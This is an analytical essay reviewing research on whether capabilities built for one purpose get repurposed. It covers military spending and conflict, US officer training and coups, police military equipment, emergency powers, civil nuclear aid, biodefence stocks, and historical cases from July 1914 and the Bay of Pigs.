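Benmelech and Monteiro analyzed democracies and autocracies separately. Among democracies, 12% more military spending was associated with a 3.6% fall in the long-run risk of conflict, relative to the average risk. Among autocracies, it was associated with a 0.84% rise, which they describe as little impact. They suggest that democracies arm to deter, while autocracies may be preparing to attack.

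The definition of democracy is broad, since each year it includes every country that scores above that year's median. On an index from 0 to 1, the median over the whole dataset is only 0.21, and about half of the countries labelled democracies score roughly 0.5 or less.

The explanation also fits the data poorly, because most of the conflicts are internal. Countries were fighting rebels or other non-state groups in 24% of the years observed, and other states in only 3%. Spending had no discernible effect on wars between states, and the long-run fall in conflict came entirely from fewer internal conflicts. Any reluctance among democracies to attack their neighbours can't explain why they have fewer rebellions when they spend more on their armies.

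The measure also tracks misuse least well for internal conflict. Battle deaths exclude deliberate attacks on civilians, so a government could use its new weapons to massacre unarmed protesters and the year could still appear peaceful in the data if nobody fought back. If its army frightens the opposition so badly that no rebellion starts, that will count as a success for deterrence. The fall in conflict was concentrated in countries divided between a few large ethnic groups, where both deterrence and repression are plausible.

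Other evidence on internal wars is less reassuring. Oliver Pamp and colleagues (2018), in *The Build-up of Coercive Capacities*, found that arms imports raised the risk of civil war in countries that were already vulnerable, such as those with weak institutions. They used instrumental variables, a method that relies on changes in arms imports that are not caused by the buyer expecting war, such as those caused by price changes. For instance, when inflation in the United States is unusually high, American weapons become relatively cheaper for foreign buyers, and a government that buys more for that reason may not be expecting war.

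### Small uses of force and full wars

Some of these findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of force. Fordham counted US uses of force, including uses short of war. If a president sent warships to frighten a government and nobody died, the episode would not appear among Benmelech and Monteiro's conflicts.

The cost model suggests that already having a force increases small uses more than wars. In the earlier example, a small operation has to be worth 100 to a government that must first build the force, but only 20 to one that already has it. With the same building cost of 80, a war that costs 1,000 to fight has to be worth 1,080 without the force and 1,000 with it, a fall of only 7%. A government that already has the force will therefore find many more small operations worthwhile but hardly any more wars. Bell and Miller also found more low-level conflict and no more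 wars, although Suh's reanalysis makes their results weak support for the model.

The studies also differ in whose behaviour they measure. Fordham studied decisions by the government that owned the forces, while Benmelech and Monteiro count a country as in conflict even if someone else attacked it. A stronger army could lead its owner to start more fights but deter others from attacking it, so the total number of conflicts it is in might barely change.

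Arms races are associated with full wars as well as disputes, so they do not fit this account, possibly because both sides are arming. A state that builds up alone may convince its neighbour that fighting is hopeless, but if the neighbour builds up too, each can come to fear that waiting will leave it weaker, the situation that leads to war in Tarar's model.

Benmelech and Monteiro also looked at pairs of states, and found no significant link between a pair's combined military spending and direct war between them. When they added indirect conflict, such as supporting the other state's enemies, 11% more combined spending was associated with a risk of conflict about 5% lower some ten years later. But this analysis covered only pairs that had fought at some point, which excludes any pair that arms had always deterred from fighting, and the link disappeared when they included every pair. Their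 data cover at most 61 conflicts. Combined spending is also a poor measure of an arms race, because it rises by the same amount whether two rivals each spend another $5 billion or one spends another $10 billion and the other spends no more than before.

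## Capacities built for one purpose and used for another

Counts of wars do not separate misuse from legitimate defence. Repurposing, which means using a capability for something other than what it was built for, is easier to identify when a law, aid programme or treaty states the capability's purpose. Researchers have looked for repurposing in military training, police equipment, emergency powers, civil nuclear technology and biodefence research.

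### Foreign military training and coups

The United States has trained tens of thousands of foreign officers, partly to teach them respect for human rights and civilian control. Some later overthrew their own civilian governments. Captain Amadou Sanogo, for example, took courses in Texas, Arizona, Virginia and Georgia before leading a coup in Mali in 2012.

*When human capital threatens the Capitol* (Savage and Caverley, 2017) looked for a wider pattern in 189 countries between 1970 and 2009. It mainly studied International Military Education and Training (IMET), an American programme that teaches officers subjects including civil-military relations. Savage and Caverley's summary in War on the Rocks, *Training the Man on Horseback* (2017), reports that countries had a military-backed coup attempt 2.7% of the time in the year after receiving no training, and about twice as often in the year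 after receiving some.

The Nation's *The Pentagon Has a Small Coup Problem* reports that 165 of 275 coups followed a year of training. There were 3,274 such years across all the countries. If coups had followed them at the same rate as years without training, there would have been about 88 instead of 165.

Savage and Caverley argue that a government can offset most kinds of aid but not training. If the Americans pay for an army's trucks, that country's president can spend what he saves on a separate guard force or on keeping the generals happy. He can't redirect an officer's skills and reputation in the same way. These matter in a coup because a few plotters have to convince the rest of the army that they will win. Sanogo had become popular on his base by teaching English, and after seizing power he wore a US Marine Corps pin. The plotters in Guinea in 2008 had trained in Germany and could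 talk discreetly to each other in German.

If this explanation is right, training should lead to more coups by soldiers but not by civilians, and other military aid should not have the same effect. The data fitted both predictions. General instability in the countries that America helps would probably have produced more coups of every kind, so the result counts against instability as the explanation. But only about one coup in nine lacked military backing, so a link between training and civilian coups could easily have gone unnoticed.

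Expectations of a coup could affect who gets training, and so make training look either safer or more dangerous than it is. The United States is supposed to cut off IMET after a coup, and countries that have just had one are the most likely to have another, so the policy should steer training away from the riskiest places. Rulers who fear their own officers can also refuse it. Saddam Hussein accepted advanced weapons during Iraq's war with Iran but would not send soldiers abroad to learn how to use them. Both tendencies would make training look safer than it is. But donors often send trainers to a country because its army meddles in politics, which would make training look more dangerous than it is.

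### Doubts about the training result

The United States runs about 34 training programmes for foreign forces. IMET accounts for 14% of the spending and 11% of the trainees, according to RAS-NSA, a Canadian research network. *Tracking the rise of United States foreign military training* (McLauchlin, Seymour and Boulanger Martel, 2022) assembles records of all the programmes, repeats the analysis, and finds that the link with coups is limited to one programme.

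This is hard to reconcile with Savage and Caverley's explanation. If training makes coups easier by giving officers skill and prestige, similar courses paid for from another budget should do the same. Many of the other programmes teach a handful of soldiers for a few days, so those might well have no effect. But RAS-NSA reports no link even for the programmes most like IMET. The new records start in 1999, when coups had become much rarer than during the Cold War, so a modest effect would be hard to detect.

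*Impact of Foreign Military Education and Training on Coups*, a doctoral dissertation, also found no relationship, using data from 1991 to 2012. It attributes the earlier disagreement partly to researchers combining Cold War years with later ones. But Savage and Caverley say they found the effect in both periods.

The dissertation adds a case study of Jordan, which has had extensive American training and many of the usual risk factors, but no coup attempt for half a century. It attributes this to the royal court's skill in balancing competing interests. Jordan is weaker evidence than it looks, because a country with a 5% chance of a coup attempt each year would still have about an 8% chance of going 50 years without one. Among 20 such countries, we would expect one or two to do so. If the annual chance were 2.7%, the chance of going 50 years without an attempt would be about 25%.

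Lists of coup leaders who trained in America are even weaker evidence. Seymour and McLauchlin (2020), in *Does U.S. military training incubate coups in Africa*, point out that American programmes had 2.4 million trainees between 1999 and 2016. In many armies, an ambitious officer needs foreign courses to get promoted. The men who took power in Mali in 2020 had reportedly trained with Americans, Germans, French and Russians. A researcher who looked only at coups would find foreign training in most of them, as Geddes's work on selection would predict, and would learn nothing about the trained officers who never attempted one. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *To Coup or Not to Coup*, an opinion piece by a serving American officer, mentions that the leader of Gabon's 2023 coup had studied in Morocco and apparently had no training ties to the United States.

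So the evidence that American training in general causes coups is weak. There is a real pattern in the IMET data, but nobody has explained why it appears there and not in similar programmes.

### What the courses teach

Counts of military trainees don't distinguish a course in artillery from one in interrogation. Scharpf and Savage (2025), in *Foreign Training, Course Content, and Political Militarization*, separated courses by content, using records of 22,000 course attendances at the School of the Americas, where the US Army taught Latin American soldiers. After the Cuban Revolution, the United States spread counterinsurgency training widely through the region. Scharpf and Savage found that counterinsurgency courses increased soldiers' influence over politics, while courses in conventional warfare stabilised civilian control. They measured soldiers' political influence in general and criticise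 earlier researchers for looking only at coups.

The difference makes sense if repurposing depends on how closely the new task resembles the old one. An officer who has learnt to find guerrilla sympathisers in a village already knows most of what he needs to watch a trade union, while an artillery officer would have to learn to do this from scratch.

*The (Unintended?) Effects of US Military Training During the Cold War*, a working paper by Martin and Romero (2024), follows graduates of the same school into their later commands. Argentina's military dictatorship (1976–1983) divided the country into zones, and having a graduate in command made a zone 33 percentage points more likely to report forced disappearances. In Colombia, brigades under graduates also had more disappearances. Graduates did not carry out more operations against armed groups in either country, so the extra victims were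 not a by-product of heavier fighting.

Martin and Romero used the armies' promotion rules and the division of territory to separate the effect of the commanders from the effect of the places they commanded. If the rules assign officers to zones without regard to how rebellious each zone is, comparing zones shows the effect of having a graduate in charge. The school may not have caused that effect, since armies chose which officers to send there and may have picked those who were already keenest on fighting subversion.

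It is also unclear what the school had taught them to do. The Pentagon released some of its manuals in 1996 after public pressure, and official reviewers had objected in 1991 to material in five of the seven they examined. In a newer version of the study, *Soft Training, Hard Repression*, Romero and Martin report finding no explicit instruction to target civilians, but they did find that the manuals blurred the line between fighting insurgents and controlling the population. A commander who took the manuals seriously could therefore have treated a student protest as part of the war.

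In Argentina, the graduates were carrying out the junta's own policy of making suspected opponents disappear. At most, their training could have made them more willing or better able to do so. When a foreign donor trains an army for counterinsurgency, whoever rules the country later decides how to use that training.

### Elite units and tanks

Western governments have recently concentrated on small, skilled units to fight jihadists in West Africa. In December 2025, special forces in Benin seized the state television station and tried to detain the president. Loyal troops, helped by Nigerian airstrikes, defeated them within hours. Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes (2026) argue in *African Coups and the Elite-Forces Trap* that such units gain prestige and confidence while defence ministries stay weak, until the soldiers think they can act without civilian permission. They cite Guinea, where special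 forces took power in 2021, and Niger, where the presidential guard did so in 2023.

All their cases are coups or coup attempts. Seymour and McLauchlin mention Chad, where foreign training of the regime's elite forces may have helped protect it from coups. Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes acknowledge that Benin received limited American assistance compared with some of its neighbours. Any government that builds one unit much stronger than the rest of its army may risk a coup, whoever does the training.

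A stronger army is not always more dangerous to its own government, though. In *How Mechanization Shapes Coups*, Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues (2022) compared armies around the world from 1979 to 2019 and found that those with more armoured vehicles per ground soldier attempted fewer coups. The predicted chance of an attempt in a given year was 3.5% for an army with few armoured vehicles and 1.8% for one more mechanised than three-quarters of the armies in the data.

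Choulis and colleagues think that tanks make the consequences of a failed coup too severe. Armoured units are usually based outside the capital, and a column driving into the city reveals the plot. Crowds can block it in narrow streets, as civilians blocked the gates of Turkish bases in 2016. If other armoured units stay loyal, the army may destroy itself. Plotters work in secret, so they cannot find out in advance who will join them, and a wrong guess is worse when both sides have more firepower.

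Another explanation is that officers like tanks and are less inclined to overthrow a government that buys them. Choulis and colleagues found that the link remained when they held military spending constant, and took this as support for their own account. But two armies with equal budgets could still differ in how happy their officers are with the equipment. Saddam Hussein's reasoning about training may also apply to tanks. If rulers who expect a coup avoid buying tanks, mechanised armies will look loyal because only secure governments have them.

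Even with that doubt, tanks are a useful contrast with training. In terms of the earlier model, shared training may make a plot easier to carry out by giving the plotters trust and a following, while tanks may make it harder even though they strengthen the army against a foreign enemy.

### Military equipment for American police

The US Defense Department's 1033 program, named after a section of a 1990s defence law, gives police forces free surplus equipment, ranging from office furniture to rifles and armoured vehicles. The law gives preference to requests for equipment to fight drugs and terrorism.

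In *Militarization and police violence* (2017), Delehanty, Mewhirter and colleagues argued that military equipment changes how police officers deal with ordinary problems. They compared this to the psychologist Abraham Maslow's "Law of the Instrument", the tendency to use a familiar tool even when another would suit the job better. They tested the idea on counties in Connecticut, Maine, Nevada and New Hampshire, and found that police killed more people where they had received more equipment. Going from no equipment to the largest amount in the data was associated with more than twice as many deaths the following year.

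A few deaths could change this large estimate a good deal, because the four states have only about 50 counties between them and the police in most of those counties kill nobody in a typical year. Edward Lawson's *TRENDS* (2019) also used equipment records to study lethal force. Lawson expected militarisation to increase lethal force by shifting officers' preferences towards violence. In a commentary for Route Fifty, *Police with Lots of Military Gear Kill Civilians More Often than Less-Militarized* (2020), a member of Delehanty's team says Lawson's results confirm and extend the team's own.

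Police forces have to request the equipment, so a sheriff who expects gunfights may ask for rifles, and the gunfights may then happen with or without them. Delehanty and colleagues tried to address this problem by counting how many dogs the police killed, since fear of armed gangs is a reason to order rifles but not to expect more danger from pets. Forces with more equipment killed more dogs too. The test accounts for dangerous neighbourhoods better than it accounts for aggressive forces, because a department full of aggressive officers might both order more rifles and shoot more dogs.

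The equipment records were also a problem. In 2017, two teams of economists reported that the program reduced crime, and officials cited this work when the Trump administration lifted restrictions on the program. Anna Gunderson and colleagues (2021), in *Counterevidence of Crime-Reduction Effects from Federal Grants of Military Equipment to Local Police*, repeated the analysis with better records for individual agencies and did not find the reduction. Kenneth Lowande (2021), in *Police Demilitarization and Violent Crime*, examined 3.8 million archived inventory entries and found that most of the variation in equipment came from sources earlier researchers had not observed.

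An inventory can mislead because it omits equipment that has been returned. Suppose one force receives an armoured vehicle in 2010 and returns it in 2013, while another receives one in 2013 and keeps it. A 2014 inventory would list only the second force's vehicle. A researcher using that inventory would assume the first force never had one, and if that force killed more people in 2011 and 2012, those deaths would count as evidence that equipment makes no difference.

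Lowande also studied a change that police chiefs did not choose. In 2015 the Obama administration ordered forces to return certain items, including tracked armoured vehicles, grenade launchers and bayonets. He compared several hundred forces that lost equipment with others that kept similar items, and found little or no effect on violent crime or officer safety. Welch and Mewhirter (2017), in *Does military equipment lead police officers to be more violent*, had cited research showing that people attack militarised police more often, and Ariel believes this also happened in the London Taser trial. Lowande's results do not support that finding, but officers on patrol rarely carry grenade launchers, so losing them may not have changed much.

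Neither Gunderson's team nor Lowande tested whether the equipment leads police to kill more people. Their work mainly concerned crime and officer safety, though it is sometimes described as having overturned the whole literature on the program. It does cast doubt on Delehanty and colleagues' result on killings, which depended on the same federal record-keeping. Researchers could use the 2015 recall to study killings directly, preferably with a list of forces that had to return weapons they actually used.

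SWAT teams, the heavily armed police units that American cities set up from the 1960s onwards for snipers, hostage-takers and similar emergencies, provide clearer evidence of repurposing. For a few years Maryland required its police forces to report every SWAT deployment. Jonathan Mummolo's *Militarization Fails to Enhance Police Safety or Reduce Crime but May Harm Police Reputation* (2018) found that about 90% of these deployments were to serve search warrants, and fewer than 5% involved a suspect who had barricaded himself in. Hostage-takers are rare, so we would expect new uses for the teams from Penrose's argument about spare capacity. Serving a warrant is lawful, however, and a judge has approved the search. If sending a SWAT team to look for drugs in a family's house is misuse, it is because the method is out of proportion to the task.

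### Emergency powers

About nine in ten constitutions let the government declare a state of emergency and temporarily gain extra powers, such as banning gatherings or detaining people without the usual court order. The drafters mean these powers for wars, uprisings and disasters. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt scored constitutions by how easily a government can declare an emergency and how much power it then gains. Declaring one is easier if the president can do so alone than if parliament has to agree first.

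*Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (2018) found that making emergencies easier to declare led governments to declare more of them after natural disasters, but not after political turmoil. The result for disasters is useful evidence because a ruler who already wants to suspend rights may well write a lax emergency clause, but she can't cause an earthquake.

Turmoil may be different because, as with military force, having an easy way to respond matters most when the occasion is minor. A constitution that makes it easy to declare an emergency could tip the decision after a moderate flood, but a government facing a revolt that could bring it down will probably declare one whatever the constitution requires.

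Countries with no emergency provisions declared emergencies more often than countries with them, which seems to be the opposite of what critics of dangerous capabilities would expect. A government without an emergency clause still has police and soldiers, but it lacks a written procedure that sets out who may declare an emergency, on what grounds and for how long. The clause is partly a capability and partly a restraint, and on this evidence the restraint may be the bigger part. The comparison is shaky because so few countries lack a clause, and those few may be unusual in other ways.

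A government may have good reasons to declare an emergency after a flood, so more frequent declarations need not mean more misuse. If emergency powers serve their purpose, they should save lives. But in *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), Bjørnskov and Voigt found that among disasters of similar severity, more people died where the constitution gave the executive greater emergency powers. Basic rights also suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency. They thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power.

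The finding on rights supports that reading better than the finding on deaths does. A government busy arresting opponents might neglect flood victims. But states with weak public services may also give their leaders sweeping emergency powers because they cannot cope any other way, and those states would have more deaths whatever their leaders intended.

A power can be used lawfully for something other than its original purpose. France declared a state of emergency after terrorists killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015. Within weeks, the authorities had used it to confine about two dozen climate activists to their homes during a United Nations climate conference in the city. Some of the activists went to court, and on 11 December, the day before the conference ended, France's highest administrative court upheld the orders. It accepted that the government could act against threats to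 public order other than the one that had led it to declare the emergency. One argument for the orders was that the terrorist threat had left the police too stretched to deal with violent protests as well.

A later government can also use an emergency power in ways its creators would never have wanted. Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president suspend civil liberties to restore order, and the republic's first president used it against uprisings from both left and right. In February 1933, after the Reichstag fire, Hitler's government had President Hindenburg use the same article to suspend freedom of speech, assembly and the press. The decree stayed in force until 1945. The experience of countries with no emergency clause suggests that Hitler might have crushed his opponents without Article 48, but the article let him do so with the president's signature, which probably made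 it easier for judges and police officers to go along.

### Civil nuclear programmes

The same reactors and skills can help produce electricity or a bomb. Matthew Fuhrmann argued in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that civil nuclear assistance therefore encourages countries to seek nuclear weapons. He studied agreements between 1950 and 2000 in which one state promised to give another state nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. States that received more of this help were more likely to begin weapons programmes and to acquire the weapons, especially if they also faced military threats.

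His reasoning is close to the cost model. Help with a civil programme provides part of what a weapons programme would need, so a government that would have thought a bomb too expensive or too difficult may change its mind. The threat matters because a country with reactors but no enemies has little reason to build a bomb.

India is the standard example. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water to run it, both on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India extracted plutonium from the reactor's fuel and used it in a nuclear explosion in 1974. It called the test peaceful, and for years its diplomats maintained that India had kept its promise.

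But India may have wanted the option of a bomb when it accepted the reactor. Governments considering weapons have good reason to sign civil agreements, because they get foreign help without having to explain why they want it. Controlling for military threats only partly solves this anticipation problem, since a government can also want a bomb for prestige.

Nicholas Miller found in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that states with nuclear power stations in operation or under construction were not significantly more likely than other states to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. About 30 countries run nuclear power stations, and most have never built a nuclear weapon. Israel and North Korea built theirs without a commercial nuclear power industry.

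Miller accepts that a nuclear energy programme makes a country technically more capable, but argues that it also creates two obstacles to building weapons. Foreign suppliers, inspectors and intelligence agencies watch the programme, so they are more likely to notice weapons work. And a country that relies on imported fuel and equipment has more to lose if other states cut it off.

A civil nuclear programme can make a weapon cheaper to build but raise its total cost by making sanctions more damaging. Suppose a country starting from nothing would spend 80 on a weapons programme and lose another 10 to sanctions, for a total of 90. A country with nuclear power stations already has engineers and materials, so it could build the weapon for 50. But sanctions would cut off its foreign fuel and leave its cities short of electricity, which would cost it another 60, for a total of 110.

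The United States used this leverage against its own allies in the 1970s. South Korea wanted a French plant for extracting plutonium, but gave up the plan after American officials warned that it could lose financing and supplies for its power reactors. Taiwan had a Canadian research reactor much like India's, and agreed under American pressure to stop its work on plutonium. It shut down the reactor in 1988 after the Americans learnt that the work had continued.

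Fuhrmann and Miller measured different things, which may account for much of their disagreement. Fuhrmann's agreements covered research reactors and training as well as power stations. A research reactor with no inspectors can be a good source of plutonium, and shutting it down does not reduce the electricity supply. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, found that technical help from the International Atomic Energy Agency was linked to weapons programmes when it concerned the fuel cycle, which includes enriching uranium and handling spent fuel. The risk seems to come more from particular kinds of assistance than from nuclear energy in general.

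The rules also became stricter after India's test, when the main exporting countries formed a group to agree on tighter conditions for nuclear sales. By 1980, promises of peaceful use were backed by inspections and a credible threat of losing supplies, whereas in 1956 there had been little to enforce them. Miller's explanation depends on these threats, so it should fit the later decades better than the earlier ones. It should also fit poorly for a country that can make its own fuel and reactors. India kept its weapons option despite losing most foreign nuclear trade after 1974, partly because it had learnt to build reactors itself.

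### Defensive biological research

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but allows states to keep germs and toxins for protective or other peaceful purposes, in quantities that those purposes justify. Scientists developing an anthrax vaccine, for example, need anthrax spores to test it, and those spores would be dangerous in a weapon.

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked for years on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's research institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland. He killed himself in 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the case against him. The FBI had earlier focused on another scientist who had worked at the same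 institute, and the government later paid that scientist several million dollars in a settlement.

Part of the case rested on genetics. The spores in the letters belonged to a laboratory variety called the Ames strain and included a few unusual mutants. Investigators collected over 1,000 samples of the strain from laboratories and tested them for four of these mutants. Only eight samples had all four, and the FBI traced every one to a single flask of spores in Ivins's care.

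A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed this work at the FBI's request. In its 2011 report, *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation of the 2001 Anthrax Letters*, the committee agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain and that the genetic results were consistent with the flask as the source. But it concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The same mutants might have appeared independently in other cultures, and the FBI had not explored this possibility thoroughly enough. The committee did not consider the rest of the evidence, such as Ivins's hours in the laboratory, and took no position on his guilt.

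The anthrax letters are good evidence of repurposing even if the FBI named the wrong man. The Ames strain was rare outside laboratories that studied anthrax, so the spores very probably descended from stocks kept for research. It remains uncertain which laboratory they came from and whether the sender was an employee, a former employee or a thief. If the sender was Ivins, the man the FBI named, nobody above him intended an attack, so a plan by the institute's leaders to use the spores cannot explain it. Without the institute's stocks, he would have had few other ways to obtain the spores.

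We cannot estimate from one attack how often this will happen, but it suggests that the number of people with access matters. Suppose 10,000 people can handle dangerous germs and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of using them in an attack. An attack would then happen about once a decade. If another 10,000 people gained access with the same screening, one would happen about every five years. After the letters, the United States spent far more on biological defence, which gave more laboratories a reason to work with dangerous germs. It also introduced background checks for people who handle them, so we cannot say whether the overall risk went up or down.

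A declared purpose can also be false from the start. After signing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union hid a large weapons programme inside Biopreparat, an organisation that was supposed to make medicines and vaccines. Soviet leaders intended to make weapons all along, though from outside the programme could look like civil research that had drifted into weapons work.

### What stood between the capability and its other use

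The areas differ in how much work someone must do to repurpose a capability and in who might stop them.

| Capability | What the other use still requires | Who might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Officers with foreign training | Enough fellow soldiers to join a coup | Loyal units |
| Tanks | Moving them into the capital, at the risk of a battle | Loyal units and crowds |
| SWAT teams | A supervisor's decision and a warrant | Police chiefs and judges |
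| Emergency powers | An order under a broadly worded law | Courts and parliaments |
| Civil nuclear programmes | Years of work on plutonium or uranium and on the weapon | Inspectors, suppliers and other governments |
| Germs for vaccine research | One person with access and the skill to prepare them | Colleagues, if they notice |

Repurposing is easiest to find where the new use is nearly the same activity as the old one. A SWAT team breaks down a door in much the same way for a drug search as for a hostage rescue, and an emergency order used to confine suspected terrorists can also be used to confine protesters. Civil nuclear programmes are at the other extreme, because turning one into a weapons programme takes years of distinctive work. That gives outsiders time to discover the work and threaten to penalise the country.

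Having somebody who could object is not always enough to keep a capability to its stated purpose. Judges see every search warrant, but they rule on the search and usually not on who carries it out. The French court heard the activists' case when the conference was almost over. The Americans, by contrast, learned of South Korea's plans before the plant existed and could withhold something South Korea wanted. Unless someone outside has both the information and the leverage, a written purpose by itself does little to limit how a capability is used.

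It also matters whether the provider can withdraw the capability. The Obama administration could recall armoured vehicles, and a supplier can stop sending reactor fuel, but a donor cannot take back counterinsurgency training once an officer has received it. The officer can use it in every later post and teach it to others, and he may end up serving a government the donor cannot influence.

These comparisons are only suggestive. Coups and anthrax attacks make the news, while a town that uses an armoured vehicle only in floods does not, so we hear about failures more reliably in some areas than in others. Making a nuclear weapon is also much harder than serving a warrant, and that might explain most of the difference even without inspectors. A fairer test would compare similar technology under different rules, and India and Taiwan come close to providing one. Both had a similar Canadian research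 reactor and a dangerous neighbour. India used its reactor to make a bomb, while Taiwan, which depended on the United States for its defence and reactor fuel, did not.

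## Historical cases of prepared operations, used and unused

Counts of wars and coups rarely show what leaders intended before they had the means to act, but leaders' memoranda, diaries and minutes sometimes do. With enough of these documents, historians can also ask what the preparations changed and whether anyone could still have called off the operation.

### July 1914

On 28 June 1914 an assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. The Austrian government blamed Serbia, and a month later declared war and shelled Belgrade. Within a week, Germany, Russia, France and Britain were also at war.

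The continental powers had detailed plans for mobilisation, which meant calling up reservists and sending them to the frontier by train. One country's mobilisation could set off another's:

1. Russia supported Serbia and wanted to threaten Austria-Hungary. Its generals warned that mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone would throw the railways into confusion if they later had to mobilise against Germany as well.
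2. Germany was allied to Austria-Hungary and expected to fight Russia and France together. Its generals planned to send most of the army through Belgium, defeat France in about six weeks, and then turn on Russia, which they expected to mobilise slowly. Each day's head start for Russia left them a day less to defeat France.
3. The German route passed through the Belgian fortress city of Liège. German troops had to capture it within days, before the Belgians had prepared to defend it. Russia could mobilise and then wait, but Germany could not.
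4. France and Russia had agreed to mobilise if Germany or one of its allies did.

A quarrel over Serbia could therefore lead within days to a German attack on Belgium and France. Russia began preliminary measures on 25 July, ordered a partial mobilisation on 29 July and a full one on 30 July. Germany mobilised on 1 August and invaded Belgium on 4 August.

Van Evera (1984) argues in *The Cult of the Offensive* that the plans were so dangerous because European leaders wrongly believed that attackers had the advantage. The French general Ferdinand Foch, for example, used a flawed calculation to argue that better firearms help the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everybody fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. With rifles that fire ten times a minute, the surplus rises to 10,000. But the attackers outnumber the defenders two to one in both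 cases, and the defenders can shoot from trenches at men crossing open ground.

If attacking is easy, a small head start is worth a lot. Van Evera explains that a state's incentive to move first depends on whether it can move secretly, how far its head start shifts the balance of forces, and how much territory that shift lets it take or hold. The French commander Joseph Joffre told the cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, urged the Austrians to mobilise because every hour of delay helped Russia. Governments also took some early measures in secret, which suggests that they thought a hidden head start was possible and worth having. Van Evera concedes that direct evidence of motives is scarce, so he infers them partly from what the leaders believed.

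The best-known evidence that war plans narrowed leaders' choices comes from 1 August 1914. After a report from London suggested that Britain might keep France out of the war, Kaiser Wilhelm II told Moltke to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke replied that this was impossible, because the staff had spent years preparing the deployment in the west and had stopped updating its eastern plan in 1913. A German railway general later wrote a book arguing that he could have moved most of the armies east within two weeks. Even if the general was right, the Kaiser had only Moltke's answer to rely on that evening.

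### Did the leaders choose war?

In *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914*, the historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that the politicians understood the plans well enough and kept control of the decision. Tsar Nicholas II approved full mobilisation on 29 July, then cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the Kaiser. He hesitated because he knew that mobilising would probably mean war with Germany. The next day his foreign minister persuaded him that war was coming anyway and that Russia had better be ready.

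In *New Light on 1914* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Trachtenberg gives two more reasons for doubting that railway timetables caused the war. First, the continental governments paid remarkably little attention to what a settlement might look like, so the timetables did not cut short a promising negotiation. Second, the danger of war was the main thing that might have made anyone compromise, so military moves were part of the bargaining and leaders could not have kept them separate from diplomacy.

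Dale Copeland, who replied to Trachtenberg in the same forum, thinks German leaders preferred a continental war to a local one against Serbia because they expected Russia to become too strong to fight later. If so, the order in which the armies mobilised matters little. One historian in Cambridge Blog's *Beginning the Great War* (2014) makes a similar case, citing an earlier meeting at which the chief of the general staff wanted war "the sooner the better", and argues that the same leaders carried out a carefully laid plan in 1914. This would be a case of anticipation, in which the wish for war explains both the plan and its use.

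Other evidence suggests that leaders chose whether to go to war. Herwig (2011), in *Military Doomsday Machine*, finds that roughly five to ten people made the decision in each country, although Britain's cabinet was somewhat larger. The Tsar and the Kaiser both rejected war during the crisis before their advisers persuaded them. Italy was allied to Germany and Austria-Hungary, and its chief of staff had offered the Austrians troops as late as April 1914. But Italy's ministers decided that Austria-Hungary had provoked the war, and they kept their country out of it.

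*Why 1914 but Not Before* (Levy and Mulligan, 2021) examines why the July crisis led to a war between the great powers when crises in 1905, 1908–9, 1911 and 1912–13 did not, despite similar conditions. Germany had planned since about 1905 to attack France first, so the plan alone cannot explain the difference. But the plan had become more rigid by 1914, because the general staff had added a surprise attack on Liège and, in 1913, dropped its alternative plan for the east.

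Levy, who had studied how routines narrowed leaders' options, later concluded that the alliances and what each government wanted already made war likely by the time of the assassination. He thought the leaders had a little freedom to act, and less as the crisis went on.

The plans probably did not make anyone want to fight, but they limited which war Germany could fight. On 1 August the Kaiser wanted to fight only Russia, but Germany had no plan for that, so a war that had started over Serbia spread to Belgium and France. The plans also left less time to reconsider, because the German army could not mobilise and wait at its own border while diplomats talked. Diplomats might not have used the extra time, since the governments had done little to agree on terms in the month they had.

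### The exile force for Cuba

In April 1961 about 1,500 Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose army defeated them within three days. The CIA had organised, trained and paid for the force.

The CIA began preparing when Cuba was still one of several possible targets. *Inspector General's Survey of the Cuban Operation* (Kirkpatrick, 1961), the agency's internal review, traces the project to an August 1959 meeting about creating a paramilitary force for crises in Latin America. By December, planners wanted to train a few exiles as instructors, who would train others to slip into Cuba and lead resistance groups.

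President Eisenhower approved a programme along these lines in March 1960, with a budget of $4.4 million, of which $1.5 million was for paramilitary work. Removing Castro was already policy by then. Pfeiffer (1979) writes in *Official History of the Bay of Pigs Operation* that the government decided that month to seek his displacement, and that the CIA did not make the decision alone.

Kirkpatrick's figures show how a plan to send in small teams became an invasion:

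| Date | Size of the force | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| June 1960 | 500 planned | About 25 teams to organise and lead resistance groups |
| November 1960 | 475 in training | A strike force with more conventional military training |
| 28 January 1961 | 644 | Kennedy authorises the CIA to continue |
| 10 March 1961 | 826 | A landing in force, supported by aircraft |
| 6 April 1961 | 1,390 | A night landing at the Bay of Pigs |
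| 17 April 1961 | 1,511 | The invasion |

The CIA branch that ran the project grew from 40 people to 588. Its officers were writing about an "invasion" and an "assault" in August 1960, months before the interdepartmental committee supervising covert operations discussed a strike force.

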